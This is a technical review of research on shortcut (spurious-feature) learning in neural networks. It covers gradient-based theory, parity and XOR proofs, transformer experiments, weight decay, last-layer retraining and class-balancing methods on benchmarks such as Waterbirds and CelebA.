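Each β is the strength of a feature, and 2ρ − 1 is the share of aligned examples minus the share of conflicting ones. At ρ = 0.95, the shortcut needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the intended feature. At ρ = 0.6 it must be five times as strong, and at ρ = 0.5 no strength is enough. When the condition holds, the expected loss on conflicting examples at first rises above that of a coin toss. The theory therefore predicts that accuracy on these examples will fall below chance early in training.

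The condition is hard to apply in advance because the researchers treat the two strengths as unknowns. But they did observe the predicted order in Waterbirds. They took training pictures of landbirds on land and showed a network the whole picture, the bird alone or the background alone. The network's outputs settled much sooner for the background than for the bird.

### Two features of known difficulty

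In photographs, it is hard to say how much simpler a background is than a bird. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) used artificial tasks in which the researchers could set the difficulty of both features. In the *parity* task, each input is a string of +1s and −1s. The intended feature is the product of one set of these values, for example ten of them, and the shortcut is the product of a separate, smaller set, for example four. The remaining values are noise. The label always equals the intended feature, and the shortcut matches the label in a fraction ρ of the examples.

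Parity is hard to learn because even someone who knows nine of the ten values can only guess whether the product is +1 or −1. The training time therefore grows exponentially with the number of values in the product.

The network had two layers and 100 neurons, and it saw new examples at every step, so it could not memorise exceptions. At ρ = 0.9, with products of four and ten values, the network first came to follow the shortcut completely and learned the intended feature only later.

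The gradient at the very start of training explains this order. Qiu and colleagues calculated how much more strongly it acts on the weights of each feature than on the weights of the noise. For a string of *n* values, with *s* in the shortcut and *c* in the intended feature, their formulas make the shortcut's advantage over the intended feature roughly proportional to

(2ρ − 1) × *n*^((*c* − *s*)/2)

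The first factor is the one in Fazla and Hashemi's condition. The second replaces the ratio of strengths, and here it follows from the difficulty of the task. If the intended feature has two more values than the shortcut, the shortcut's advantage grows in proportion to the length of the string. With four more, it grows with the square of the length. If ρ is close enough to 0.5, the first factor can cancel this advantage, so that the shortcut no longer has the larger gradient.

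### Deriving the slowdown

A fitted shortcut also weakens the gradient towards the intended feature. Suppose that one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible and the rest still outputs almost nothing. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies, so the network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of ρ. This leaves two kinds of error:

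- On an aligned example, the correct label has probability ρ, so the remaining error is 1 − ρ.
- On a conflicting example, the correct label has probability 1 − ρ, so the remaining error is ρ.

An example's pull towards the intended feature is proportional to its remaining error. Aligned examples make up a share ρ of the data and conflicting ones a share 1 − ρ, so the average pull is

ρ(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)ρ = 2ρ(1 − ρ)

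If the shortcut carried no information, the network would give each label a probability of ½ at this stage, so the error on every example and the average pull would both be ½. Dividing the first result by this ½ gives the slowdown factor, 4ρ(1 − ρ).

| Correlation strength ρ | Conflicting examples per 100 | Factor 4ρ(1 − ρ) | Gradient weaker by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 1 | no change |
| 0.6 | 40 | 0.96 | 1.04 times |
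| 0.8 | 20 | 0.64 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.36 | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.19 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 1 | about 0.04 | 25 times |

The two terms in the sum are equal, so the conflicting examples always supply half of the remaining pull, however rare they are. At ρ = 0.99, they make up only 1% of the data. With batches of 64 examples, the size Qiu and colleagues used, just over half of the batches would contain none. If a network memorises its few conflicting examples, as the networks of Shah and colleagues seem to have done, it can then become more confident in the shortcut on all the other examples and lose most of the remaining pull.

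When ρ = 1, the factor is zero. This is consistent with Murali and colleagues' finding that one network relied on a perfectly correlated digit. Another of their networks did not rely on equally reliable vehicle pictures, but this does not contradict the derivation, which applies only after a network has fitted the shortcut. The vehicles were probably harder to learn than the clothes the network had to classify.

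The factor describes the gradient at one moment and doesn't give the total training time. It assumes that the shortcut is already fully fitted and that separate parts of the network handle the two features. Still, it matches the main trend in the experiments, because it falls slowly at first and steeply as ρ nears 1. Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs until the network reached a correlation of 0.95 with the intended feature, which corresponds to an unbiased accuracy of 97.5%. The number of epochs changed little until ρ reached about 0.8 and then rose sharply.

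Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the intended feature for longer, which makes sense because the network fits them sooner and the gradient weakens earlier. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the intended feature noticeably slowed learning.

At ρ = 0.99, the network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, but it had an unlimited supply of new examples. When the researchers limited the training set to 20,000 examples, many parity runs ended with little use of the intended feature. So a shortcut that only delays learning of the intended feature when data is unlimited can leave that feature largely unused at the end of training when the dataset is fixed.

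### The shortcut stays in the network

Qiu and colleagues found that most neurons either had large weights on the values that make up the shortcut or came to have large weights on those of the intended feature. The shortcut neurons hardly changed their role later, and the network learned the intended feature mainly by using neurons that had not learned the shortcut. They infer that a small network might never learn the intended feature if the shortcut occupies too many of its neurons.

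It is harder to tell what a single neuron responds to in image networks, so the researchers fitted one new final layer to predict the intended feature and another to predict the shortcut. Very few neurons had large weights in both layers, which suggests that image networks also use mostly separate neurons for the two features.

A network can keep the shortcut even after it answers every unbiased example correctly. Let *C* be the strength of the intended feature's contribution to the output and *S* the strength of the shortcut's. The combined contribution is *C* + *S* on aligned examples and *C* − *S* on conflicting ones. The network is right on conflicting examples as soon as *C* exceeds *S*, so its errors can disappear while *S* is still large.

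Training puts little pressure on the model to remove what is left of *S*, because the shortcut is still right most of the time and adds confidence on aligned examples. At ρ = 0.9, the value of *S* that minimises the loss is 2.2 when *C* is zero. As *C* grows without limit, the loss formula given by Qiu and colleagues implies that this value falls to about 1.1, half the original, although they state that it goes to zero. The case that the shortcut persists is therefore stronger than they claim.

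In the experiments, the shortcut remained easy to read from the network's internal values when ρ was high, even after long training and with a penalty on large weights. At ρ = 0.6, it became harder to read as the network learned the intended feature. The shortcut rate on unbiased data would not show this difference, because it falls to 50% in both cases.

### When both features develop together

The clean order of shortcut first and intended feature second does not hold for every task. Qiu and colleagues also tested *staircase* functions, which depend on the sign of a sum such as

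*x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + …

Unlike parity, a staircase lets a network improve its predictions by learning only part of the function. The first value alone gives some information about the answer, and each term the network learns makes the next one easier to find. The name comes from the learning curve, which rises in steps.

In their example, the shortcut was a staircase with seven terms and the intended feature was one with fourteen. Both begin with terms that are easy to learn, so the network learned parts of both from the start. How much of each it learned depended on their relative complexity and on ρ. The researchers argue that staircases resemble real data more closely than parities do, because real features also have easy and hard parts. For example, a network might learn the colour of a bird's plumage early and the shape of its bill much later. If real data does resemble staircases,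 an early checkpoint would reflect a mixture of the shortcut and the intended feature, and methods that use a network's early errors to find examples where the two conflict can fail.

Most of the evidence for a strict order therefore comes from tasks with a large gap in difficulty between the shortcut and the intended feature. Qiu and colleagues likewise criticize the usual image benchmarks for using shortcuts that are much simpler than the intended features.

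### A proof that covers the whole training run

Qiu and colleagues analysed separate moments of training and had to assume the network's state at the start of each. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gave the first proof that follows a non-linear network from its random initial weights through a full training run on such a task.

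The experiment used a small parity problem called XOR ("exclusive or"). Each input consists of *d* values of +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether the first two differ. Neither of these values predicts the label on its own. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in a fraction ρ of the examples, and the rest are noise. The shortcut is *linear*, meaning the network can use it by giving one input a large weight, while XOR requires a combination of two inputs. The network has two layers, which train together on new examples at every step.

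Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output. From then on, every neuron pushes the answer in the direction of the shortcut.
2. The weights on the shortcut then grow exponentially. The weights on XOR can grow by a similar percentage per step, but the gradient also adds a fixed amount at each step, and this is smaller for XOR by a factor of about √*d*. The shortcut therefore gets a large head start. By the end of this phase, the network's answers on typical inputs depend entirely on the shortcut.
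3. The third phase takes up most of the run. The network is now confident on aligned examples, so their gradients shrink and the growth of the shortcut slows down. The gradient towards XOR becomes exponentially small as the shortcut's weights increase.

The theorem describes the network after roughly the number of steps that would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting examples, with a probability that approaches 1. The theorem does not cover further training, so it proves a delay but not a permanent failure.

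It also requires conflicting examples to become vanishingly rare. Their share, 1 − ρ, has to shrink faster than 1/log *d* as the inputs get longer, so the theorem does not apply to a fixed ρ such as 0.95. The reason lies in the third phase. If *q* is the probability that the network gives to the shortcut's answer, the shortcut's weight *w* changes at each step by about

η × *w* × (ρ − *q*)

The weight grows while *q* is below ρ and shrinks once *q* is above it. The slowdown factor follows from the same balance point, *q* = ρ, where the shortcut is fitted. The proof requires the weight to keep growing until *q* is within about 1/log *d* of 1, which is possible only if ρ is even closer to 1. The first two phases don't need this condition, so the proof that the shortcut gets ahead holds for any fixed ρ above 0.5. Only the proof that it stays ahead requires a correlation this close to 1.

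### What changes when conflicting examples stay common

For a fixed ρ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation, which they call preliminary evidence. They raised the share of conflicting examples in small networks with ten neurons and inputs of 100 values. When there were enough of these examples, the shortcut's weights grew exponentially as before but then shrank. This weakened the suppression of XOR, and several neurons began to learn it around step 500. The network ended up with separate groups of neurons for the two features, and the XOR group was larger when conflicting examples were more common. As in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the shortcut never disappeared completely.

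The calculation follows a single idealised neuron that has already fitted the shortcut. Its weight on XOR grows exponentially at the rate

2ρ(1 − ρ) × log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

The first part is the average pull from the slowdown derivation. The second part increases with ρ and partly offsets the slowdown. This is because a neuron that has learned a stronger shortcut also has a larger effect on the output, which speeds up everything else it learns. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it takes nearly five times as long to overtake the shortcut at ρ = 0.99 as at 0.9, and about 32 times as long at 0.999.

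In this idealised case, the intended feature always overtakes the shortcut eventually if ρ is below 1, but this can take far longer than a normal training run. The ratios are only rough because the calculation leaves out the interaction between neurons and the effect of the growing XOR weight on the loss. Experiments on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, give more direct evidence about these late shifts away from the shortcut.

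### Features that a network has learned but does not use

A low score on conflicting examples can mean that the network never learned the intended feature, or that it learned the feature but gives it too little weight. *Last-layer retraining* helps distinguish these cases. The earlier layers of a network turn an input into a list of internal values, and the last layer combines these into an answer. Researchers freeze the earlier layers and fit a new last layer, usually on balanced data in which the shortcut is useless. If accuracy on conflicting examples then rises sharply, the earlier layers must already have contained information about the intended feature.

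Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer at the end of each epoch, so they could plot learning curves for both what the network had learned and what it used. Retraining consistently improved worst-group accuracy, with the largest gain early in training, mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut neurons. This fits their finding that the shortcut and the intended feature occupy separate neurons, since a new last layer could not easily reduce the influence of one feature if the same neurons carried both.

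The method is limited when a network was already trained on other data, as is usual with Waterbirds. Qiu and colleagues note that the intended feature is often easy to read from such networks before the biased training begins. In that case, a good score after retraining shows that the feature is present, but not that the network learned it during the biased training.

Some studies had found that retraining the last layer helps even when the new data are as biased as the original training set, which would mean that the procedure itself somehow corrects the bias. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that the explanation was *neural collapse*, in which the internal values of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single average. Aligned examples would dominate that average and bias the last layer. New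 examples would not have collapsed this way, so a last layer fitted to them might find a fairer boundary, with as much room as possible on either side.

Their experiments did not support this explanation. On two image and two text datasets, they saw no clear collapse, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained last layer was still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. The margin width for a group of examples was only weakly related to accuracy on that group.

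They found a simpler explanation, the balance of the data. They varied the ratio of conflicting to aligned examples from 0.05 (ρ of about 0.95) to 1 (ρ = 0.5), separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only if its data were better balanced than the original training data. With worse balance, it lowered worst-group accuracy. Retrained networks performed much like networks trained from the start at the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity.

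This also explains the earlier results. On Waterbirds, researchers had usually retrained on part of the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, they had trained the original networks with a poor class-balancing method, which left more room for improvement.

The slowdown derivation also implies that a last layer fitted at the same ρ should rely on the shortcut about as much as before, because the best weight for a shortcut depends on ρ in the data used to fit it. However, Qiu and colleagues improved robustness by retraining on the biased training data itself. They added a heavy penalty that forces many of the last layer's weights to zero, and Hill and colleagues did not, so both findings can be right.

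## When does longer training remove a shortcut?

If some training examples conflict with the shortcut, the intended feature should eventually overtake it, at least in LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised one-neuron calculation. Small transformers trained for thousands of epochs sometimes switch to the intended feature, depending on the task, the network and the data. Some of them later switch back to the shortcut.

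### Grokking, the precedent for late improvement

The best-known late change in training is *grokking*, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) credits the discovery to Power and colleagues. In 2022, they trained small transformers on modular arithmetic (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime). The models soon got about 100% of the training problems right but stayed at chance on new ones. They reached about 100% on new problems only after orders of magnitude more steps.

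Later work linked the rise to an orderly internal representation of the numbers, which replaces memorised answers, and found that the delay depends on the size of the weights. Stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, shortens the delay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) shows that weight decay isn't essential by deriving grokking without it in a simple mathematical model. In that model, leftover weights on irrelevant inputs can keep test accuracy low even when the weight on the intended feature is almost right.

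Grokking is rare outside such tasks. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) re-examined a reported case with handwritten digits. That case relied on initial weights more than four times their usual size and on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images, and the delay disappeared under standard training.

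Memorising answers also differs from learning a shortcut, because a shortcut keeps working on every new aligned example. Memorised answers don't help with new examples, so ordinary validation reveals the problem.

### A shortcut inside a sum

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) tracked small transformers as they trained on a task with a built-in shortcut. Each input is a sequence of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label is whether their sum is odd or even (its parity), and the shortcut is the parity of the largest number. In the sequence 3, 8, 14, 5, 6, the sum is 36 and the largest number is 14. Both are even, so the example is aligned. If the 6 were a 7, the sum would be odd while the largest number stayed even, so the example would be conflicting.

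The shortcut requires only one of the five numbers, while the intended rule requires all of them because changing any one from odd to even changes the answer.

The training data was a fixed set of 16,384 examples, of which about 1,640 were conflicting at ρ = 0.9. The transformers had one or two layers, each with one or two *attention heads*, which are components that select which input positions to take information from. Each run lasted 15,000 epochs, or 60,000 gradient steps, and the researchers ran every setting with 30 seeds.

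Every 100 epochs, they tested the model on 2,048 aligned and 2,048 conflicting examples. A run counted as successful if the model got all 2,048 conflicting examples right in any of these tests. The table shows the share of successful runs at a weight decay of 0.1.

| Model | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
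| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

The largest model did worst on balanced data (ρ = 0.5), which developers would normally want. None of its 30 runs succeeded at that setting, compared with 23 of 30 at ρ = 0.9, a difference far too large to be explained by random seeds. The effect was reversed in the smallest model.

The pattern for two-layer models held when the shortcut was the parity of the first number. With that shortcut, the two-layer, two-head model succeeded in 0%, 67% and 77% of runs. One-layer models succeeded most often at ρ = 0.7, in 23% of runs with one head and 33% with two. At ρ = 0.9, those rates fell to 7% and 3%.

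In another version, the label was the remainder when the sum is divided by three, and the shortcut was the first number's remainder. An uninformative shortcut is then right a third of the time (ρ = 0.33). The two-layer, two-head model never succeeded at that value, but it succeeded in 90% of runs at ρ = 0.5 and 93% at ρ = 0.15. The shortcut is also informative at ρ = 0.15, because it is right less often than chance and is therefore evidence against the answer it gives.

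### The two phases of a successful run

At ρ = 0.9, the models first learned the shortcut. By the first test, at epoch 100, accuracy was close to 100% on aligned examples and had fallen towards zero on conflicting ones.

Most of the one-layer models stayed in this phase until the end of training. No run with one head ever got more than 3% of the conflicting examples right. The successful two-layer runs went on to a second phase. Their accuracy on conflicting examples rose to 100%, abruptly in some runs and gradually in others, while their accuracy on aligned examples stayed high apart from a few brief dips.

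The second phase began from a few hundred to more than 10,000 epochs into training. A researcher who stopped at epoch 2,000 would have counted many runs as failures that later succeeded. Likewise, some of the seven failed runs might have succeeded with training beyond epoch 15,000.

### The proposed mechanism and the evidence for it

Chou and Hoang call their explanation *shortcut saturation*. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it gets the aligned examples right with high confidence, so they produce almost no gradient. It still gets the conflicting examples wrong, so they keep producing large gradients. In a two-layer model, these gradients can build the intended rule in parts of the network that the shortcut doesn't use. In a one-layer model, both rules need the same weights, and the model keeps the shortcut. With balanced data, the shortcut never saturates, so this process can't start.

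To test this, the researchers calculated the gradient separately for aligned and conflicting examples. At the end of training at ρ = 0.9, the gradient from conflicting examples was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from aligned examples in one-layer, one-head models and 16.8 times as large in two-layer, two-head models. At ρ = 0.5, the two gradients were about equal in size.

These ratios are weaker evidence than they appear. According to the slowdown derivation, if a model has fully fitted the shortcut and learned nothing else, its error is ρ/(1 − ρ) times as large on a conflicting example as on an aligned one. That ratio is 9 at ρ = 0.9 and 2.3 at ρ = 0.7, close to the 8.8 and 2.4 measured in the one-layer, one-head models, which rarely succeeded. But at ρ = 0.9 the training set has nine aligned examples for every conflicting one, so overall the two groups influence training equally.

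The gradients also pointed in almost opposite directions. In the one-layer, one-head models, their cosine similarity ended at −0.98 (−1 means opposite and 1 means the same). A ninefold gradient per conflicting example is therefore expected in a model that is stuck. The larger ratio in two-layer models was measured at the end of training, after most of them had learned the intended rule at some point, so it can't show what started the change.

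The direction of the gradients has the same limitation. Among two-layer, two-head runs at ρ = 0.9, the average cosine similarity at the end was 0.10 in successful runs and −0.65 in failed ones. But a model that has learned the sum rule can treat the two groups the same way, so the agreement may result from success. At ρ = 0.5, the conflict between the gradients also disappeared in 28 of 30 runs, and none of them succeeded.

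The attention heads show more clearly what changed, though not why. At ρ = 0.7 and above, all the models developed a head that ranked the numbers by size, as the shortcut requires. By the end of training at ρ = 0.9, successful two-layer, two-head runs placed 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in failed runs. These figures come from a single test sequence used for every run.

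Chou and Hoang describe all this evidence as correlational. They did not, for example, test whether a model trained on balanced data would succeed if the gradient from aligned examples were suppressed.

### Successes that did not last

With a weight decay of 0.4 instead of 0.1, the two-layer, two-head model still succeeded in 21 of 30 runs at ρ = 0.9, but in 15 of those 21 it later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut. The success rate is 70% by the paper's definition and 20% if we count only the six runs in which the model still followed the intended rule at the end.

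Under this definition, each run has 150 chances to succeed, and nothing that happens afterwards counts. The required score is also strict. One run of the one-layer, two-head model reached 99.95% on conflicting examples, a single error in 2,048, and then fell to 3%. It counts as a failure, although it came as close to the intended rule as some runs that count as successes.

At the lower weight decay, some runs also lost the intended rule after finding it. The paper does not report how many, and its plot of the 30 curves ends each curve at its first success. In two-layer models, 97–100% of the attention heads met the paper's test for using the intended rule at the moment of success, compared with 63–67% at the last checkpoint. The 77% in the table is therefore the share of runs that found the intended rule at least once, and the share that ended with it is probably lower.

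### Why did a stronger shortcut help here?

These results seem to contradict Qiu and colleagues' finding that a stronger correlation slows learning of the intended feature. The two studies differ in several ways.

| | Qiu and colleagues | Chou and Hoang |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | New examples at every step in the main experiments, fixed sets in others | A fixed set of 16,384 examples |
| Inputs to the shortcut | Separate from those of the intended feature | One of the five numbers in the sum |
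| Network | Two layers, 100 neurons | Transformers with one or two layers |
| Weight decay | None by default | 0.1 or 0.4 |
| Outcome | Epochs until unbiased accuracy reaches 97.5% | Share of runs that ever reach 100% on conflicting examples |

One outcome measure is how long learning takes, and the other is how often it happens within a fixed time. A stronger shortcut could in principle delay the intended feature in every run and still make it more likely to appear eventually. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because no run of the largest model succeeded in 15,000 epochs of balanced training.

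Limited training data doesn't resolve the conflict either. Qiu and colleagues also trained on fixed sets of 40,000 parity examples, and a correlation above 0.9 significantly worsened the final result. If limited data were enough to make a strong shortcut helpful, the shortcut should have helped there too.

Capacity accounts for part of the difference. The one-layer transformers succeeded less often as ρ rose to 0.9, which fits Qiu and colleagues' warning that a shortcut can take up too much of a small network. But depth did not always help. When the label was the sum modulo 3 and the shortcut was the largest number modulo 3, the one-layer, one-head model succeeded in 50% of runs at ρ = 0.5, while no two-layer setting exceeded 27%. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal.

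The task itself may be a better explanation, although neither study tested it. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) explains that knowing only part of the combination in a parity task doesn't help a learner predict the answer, so the examples look like random noise until it finds the whole combination. With balanced data, a transformer that has worked out which numbers are odd won't predict any better until it combines that information for all five.

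When the training set is biased, the parity of the largest number predicts the label. To use this shortcut, the model must learn to tell odd numbers from even ones, which is also the first step towards computing the parity of the sum. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the shortcut and the intended feature depended on separate inputs, so learning the shortcut didn't help the model learn the intended feature. They list this complete separation as a limitation, since features in real data may overlap.

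Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this account. They scored how well the attention heads distinguished odd from even numbers, with a maximum possible score of 0.867. When the two-layer, two-head model was relying most on the largest number, the score was 0.80 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.29 at ρ = 0.5. The account also explains why a shortcut that is usually wrong helped in the task with three remainders, because that shortcut also rewards the model for computing the remainder of a single number.

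In an easier version of the task, with numbers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, the two-layer, two-head model succeeded in all ten runs at every ρ, including 0.5. This version has only about 161,000 possible sequences, compared with 3.2 million in the original, so a training set of the same size covers a much larger share of them. Balanced data is therefore not harmful in itself, but training on it failed when the rule was too hard to learn without the hint that the shortcut provided.

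Theoretical work supports the idea that training data can be more useful when they differ from the test data. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that some tasks can be learned from one distribution of examples but not from the distribution used in the test. The proof assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) uses the term "positive distribution shift" for changes to the training data that make a hard task such as parity easier to learn.

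The benefit must disappear as ρ approaches 1, because a training set without conflicting examples does not favour the sum over the largest number. Chou and Hoang tested no value between 0.9 and 1 on these tasks, so the turning point is unknown. They also do not report training accuracy, which would show whether the models in the failed runs at ρ = 0.5 had memorised their 16,384 examples. If they had, they stopped learning mainly because no training errors remained, rather than because the shortcut had saturated.

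The mechanism is also in dispute. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that confidence on aligned examples suppresses the intended feature, whereas Chou and Hoang think the model needs that confidence before it can learn the feature. Aligned examples also follow the intended rule, so when their gradients vanish, the model stops learning both the rule and the shortcut from them. The two results can both be true, since the proof applies only when conflicting examples are extremely rare. Adding a sixth number that supplies the shortcut but does not count towards the sum would test the hint explanation directly. If a strong correlation still helped, that explanation would be wrong.

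### Weight decay and the size of the weights

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, propose a general theory of when networks stop using shortcuts. In their theory, a network can fit the training data through either the shortcut or the intended feature, and the shortcut solution has the larger *norm*, here the sum of the squares of all the weights. Once the network has fitted the data, the loss has little effect on the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. This slowly moves the network from the shortcut solution to the intended one.

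The predicted delay is proportional to

(1 / ηλ) × log(*V*_shortcut / *V*_intended)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and each *V* is the norm of a solution. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay. The theory predicts that the network keeps the shortcut if weight decay is weak, abandons it late if weight decay is moderate, and learns little of anything if weight decay is strong.

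The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers gave each class its own border colour and trained a small convolutional network for 200 epochs at ρ = 0.95. They then tested it on pictures without borders.

| Weight decay | Norm during training | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | Grows | 58–69% |
| 0.05–0.3 | Peaks, then falls by up to 22% | 55–58% |
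| 0.5–1.0 | Falls by 42–64% | 26–44% |

The norm matched the prediction, but the accuracy did not. Truong and Truong state that accuracy peaks at moderate weight decay, but in their own figures it is highest at weak weight decay. A larger network, ResNet-18, did score best at a moderate setting (69.8% at 0.1, compared with 60.0% at 0.01 and 49.5% at 1.0), although these are single runs. The predicted relationship between weight decay and delay held in modular arithmetic, the original setting for grokking, but not in the border task.

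The premise that the shortcut solution has the larger norm is also uncertain. It is part of the formal definition, but the argument for why networks reach the shortcut first depends on the shortcut having the smaller norm. A shortcut combined with memorised exceptions might well need large weights, while a simple rule based on border colour might not.

A second experiment kept weight decay at 0.1 and varied the correlation ρ. Accuracy without borders was 78.2% at ρ = 0.5, 74.8% at 0.8, 58.5% at 0.95 and 10.2% at 1. The last figure is about chance level for ten classes. These results agree with Qiu and colleagues. They also fit the hint explanation, since recognising a border colour does not help a model recognise a truck. The comparison has no balanced condition, because a border that is right half the time is still highly informative with ten classes.

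If conflicting examples drive the change, we would expect the network not to escape the shortcut at ρ = 1, and it didn't. This result is harder to explain if weight decay drives the change. At ρ = 1 both features fit every training example perfectly, which is the situation the weight-decay theory describes, so the network should eventually have moved to the intended feature if that solution had the smaller norm. Either the intended solution did not have the smaller norm, or 200 epochs were too few.

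Weight decay did not help on the two standard benchmarks. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every setting from 0.0001 to 1.0. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut, it fell slightly as weight decay increased, from 89.1% to 87.0%. Truong and Truong attribute this to features that are too entangled for the norm to show which one the network is using. A simpler possible explanation for Waterbirds is that they trained the network from random weights. Qiu and colleagues note that such networks fail to learn the birds at all on this dataset. Longer training or a better weight decay can't shift a network to a feature it can't learn from the data.

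### When later data restore the shortcut

In all these experiments, the correlation stayed the same throughout training. In the option-A models, new data without the shortcut undid some of its effects. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse order in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, training a network first on data with a weak shortcut and then on data with a strong one.

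In one experiment, researchers laid a texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph, using a different texture for each class, and varied the fraction of images in which the texture matched the object (ρ). After early training at ρ = 0.1, which is chance level for ten classes, two kinds of network averaged 30.5% accuracy on images whose texture and object conflicted, and chose the texture's class on 6.8% of them. After early training at ρ = 0.75, they averaged 8.8% accuracy and chose the texture's class on 74.7%.

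The researchers then continued training on images in which the texture was a strong cue. After one epoch, the first group's accuracy on conflicting images fell from 30.5% to 4.7%, and the networks chose the texture's class on 82.7% of them. After 48 epochs, accuracy was zero and the networks always chose the texture's class, regardless of the correlation at the start.

The benefit lasted longer in a simpler task with textured handwritten digits. After one epoch on strongly biased data, a small convolutional network still scored 63.3% on conflicting images if its early training used ρ = 0.25, compared with 12.5% if it used ρ = 0.75. How quickly the shortcut takes over therefore depends on the task. Park and colleagues recommend keeping the shortcut unreliable throughout later training rather than only at the beginning.

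## When does unbiased accuracy fall late in training, and which checkpoint should be kept?

Some of Chou and Hoang's small transformers learned the intended rule and later stopped following it. Image and text classifiers can also lose accuracy on conflicting examples while their training data stay the same. One known cause is repeating a few rare examples many times, which is a common remedy for uneven data. The last checkpoint can then be much worse than an earlier one, but finding the better one requires validation data that many developers don't have.

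### Three ways to balance the classes

In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues studied this problem in *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a network already trained on other data. Their three main datasets have classes of unequal size. Waterbirds has 3.31 landbirds for each waterbird, CelebA has 5.71 non-blond people for each blond one, and CivilComments has 7.85 harmless comments for each toxic one. In CivilComments, the shortcut is whether a comment mentions an identity, such as a gender or religion.

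They compared three ways of giving the classes equal influence:

- *Subsetting* removes random examples from the larger class before training until the classes are the same size.
- *Upsampling* keeps all the data but draws equally often from each class, so examples from the smaller class come up more often.
- *Upweighting* draws examples as usual but multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the class ratio, which is 5.71 in CelebA.

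Upsampling and upweighting have the same average effect on the gradient. All three methods balance the classes but not the groups, so the shortcut remains. In CelebA, 98% of the men are non-blond, and about 89% of the men in upsampled batches still are.

### The collapse and its likely cause

LaBonte and colleagues trained each network until its training loss was close to zero, which on CelebA took about three times the usual number of steps. With upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training on CelebA and CivilComments, the two more imbalanced datasets, and could end up no better than without balancing. Subsetting did best on CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy averaged 74.1% over three seeds.

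One explanation is that the networks overfit to the rarest group in the smaller class. CelebA's training set has 24,267 blond people, of whom only 1,387 are men. If each epoch draws as many images as the dataset contains, upsampling shows the network each blond person about 67 times in 20 epochs and each non-blond person about 12 times. The network can memorise the blond men individually and keep using gender to classify everyone else.

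In a small example from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) gave a linear classifier a shortcut, an intended feature and 1,200 columns of random noise, which it could use to memorise individual examples. When they upsampled the rare groups, the classifier did well on new examples only if they stopped training at the right time.

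If a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier trained for long enough without weight decay is known to approach the boundary with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples have. The benefit of upweighting therefore fades with time, whereas subsetting removes examples and can move the final boundary. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but the same effect would explain why upweighted runs can end up no better than unbalanced ones.

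Subsetting has a different weakness because it can discard most of a small group. In Waterbirds, it cuts the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 and leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which lowers worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, by contrast, it keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried a mixture, removing part of the larger class and then upsampling the smaller one. This beat all three methods on Waterbirds (81.1%) and CivilComments (77.6%). On CelebA, it reduced the collapse but did not match subsetting.

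### Later evidence on the collapse

Hill and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 but balanced the groups instead of the classes, so that gender no longer predicted hair colour in the training batches. Worst-group accuracy still collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments with both upsampling and upweighting. This supports the overfitting explanation, because the shortcut no longer helped the model fit the batches. Group upsampling also repeats rare examples even more than class upsampling does. It draws each photo of a blond man about 29 times per epoch and each photo of a non-blond woman about once every two epochs.

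Networks seem to retain the intended feature even when worst-group accuracy collapses. A CelebA network trained with upweighting had very poor worst-group accuracy, but retraining only its last layer on class-balanced held-out data raised that accuracy to within one standard deviation of the best fully trained network's. Average accuracy differed only modestly between upsampling, upweighting and no balancing, so it barely reflected the collapse.

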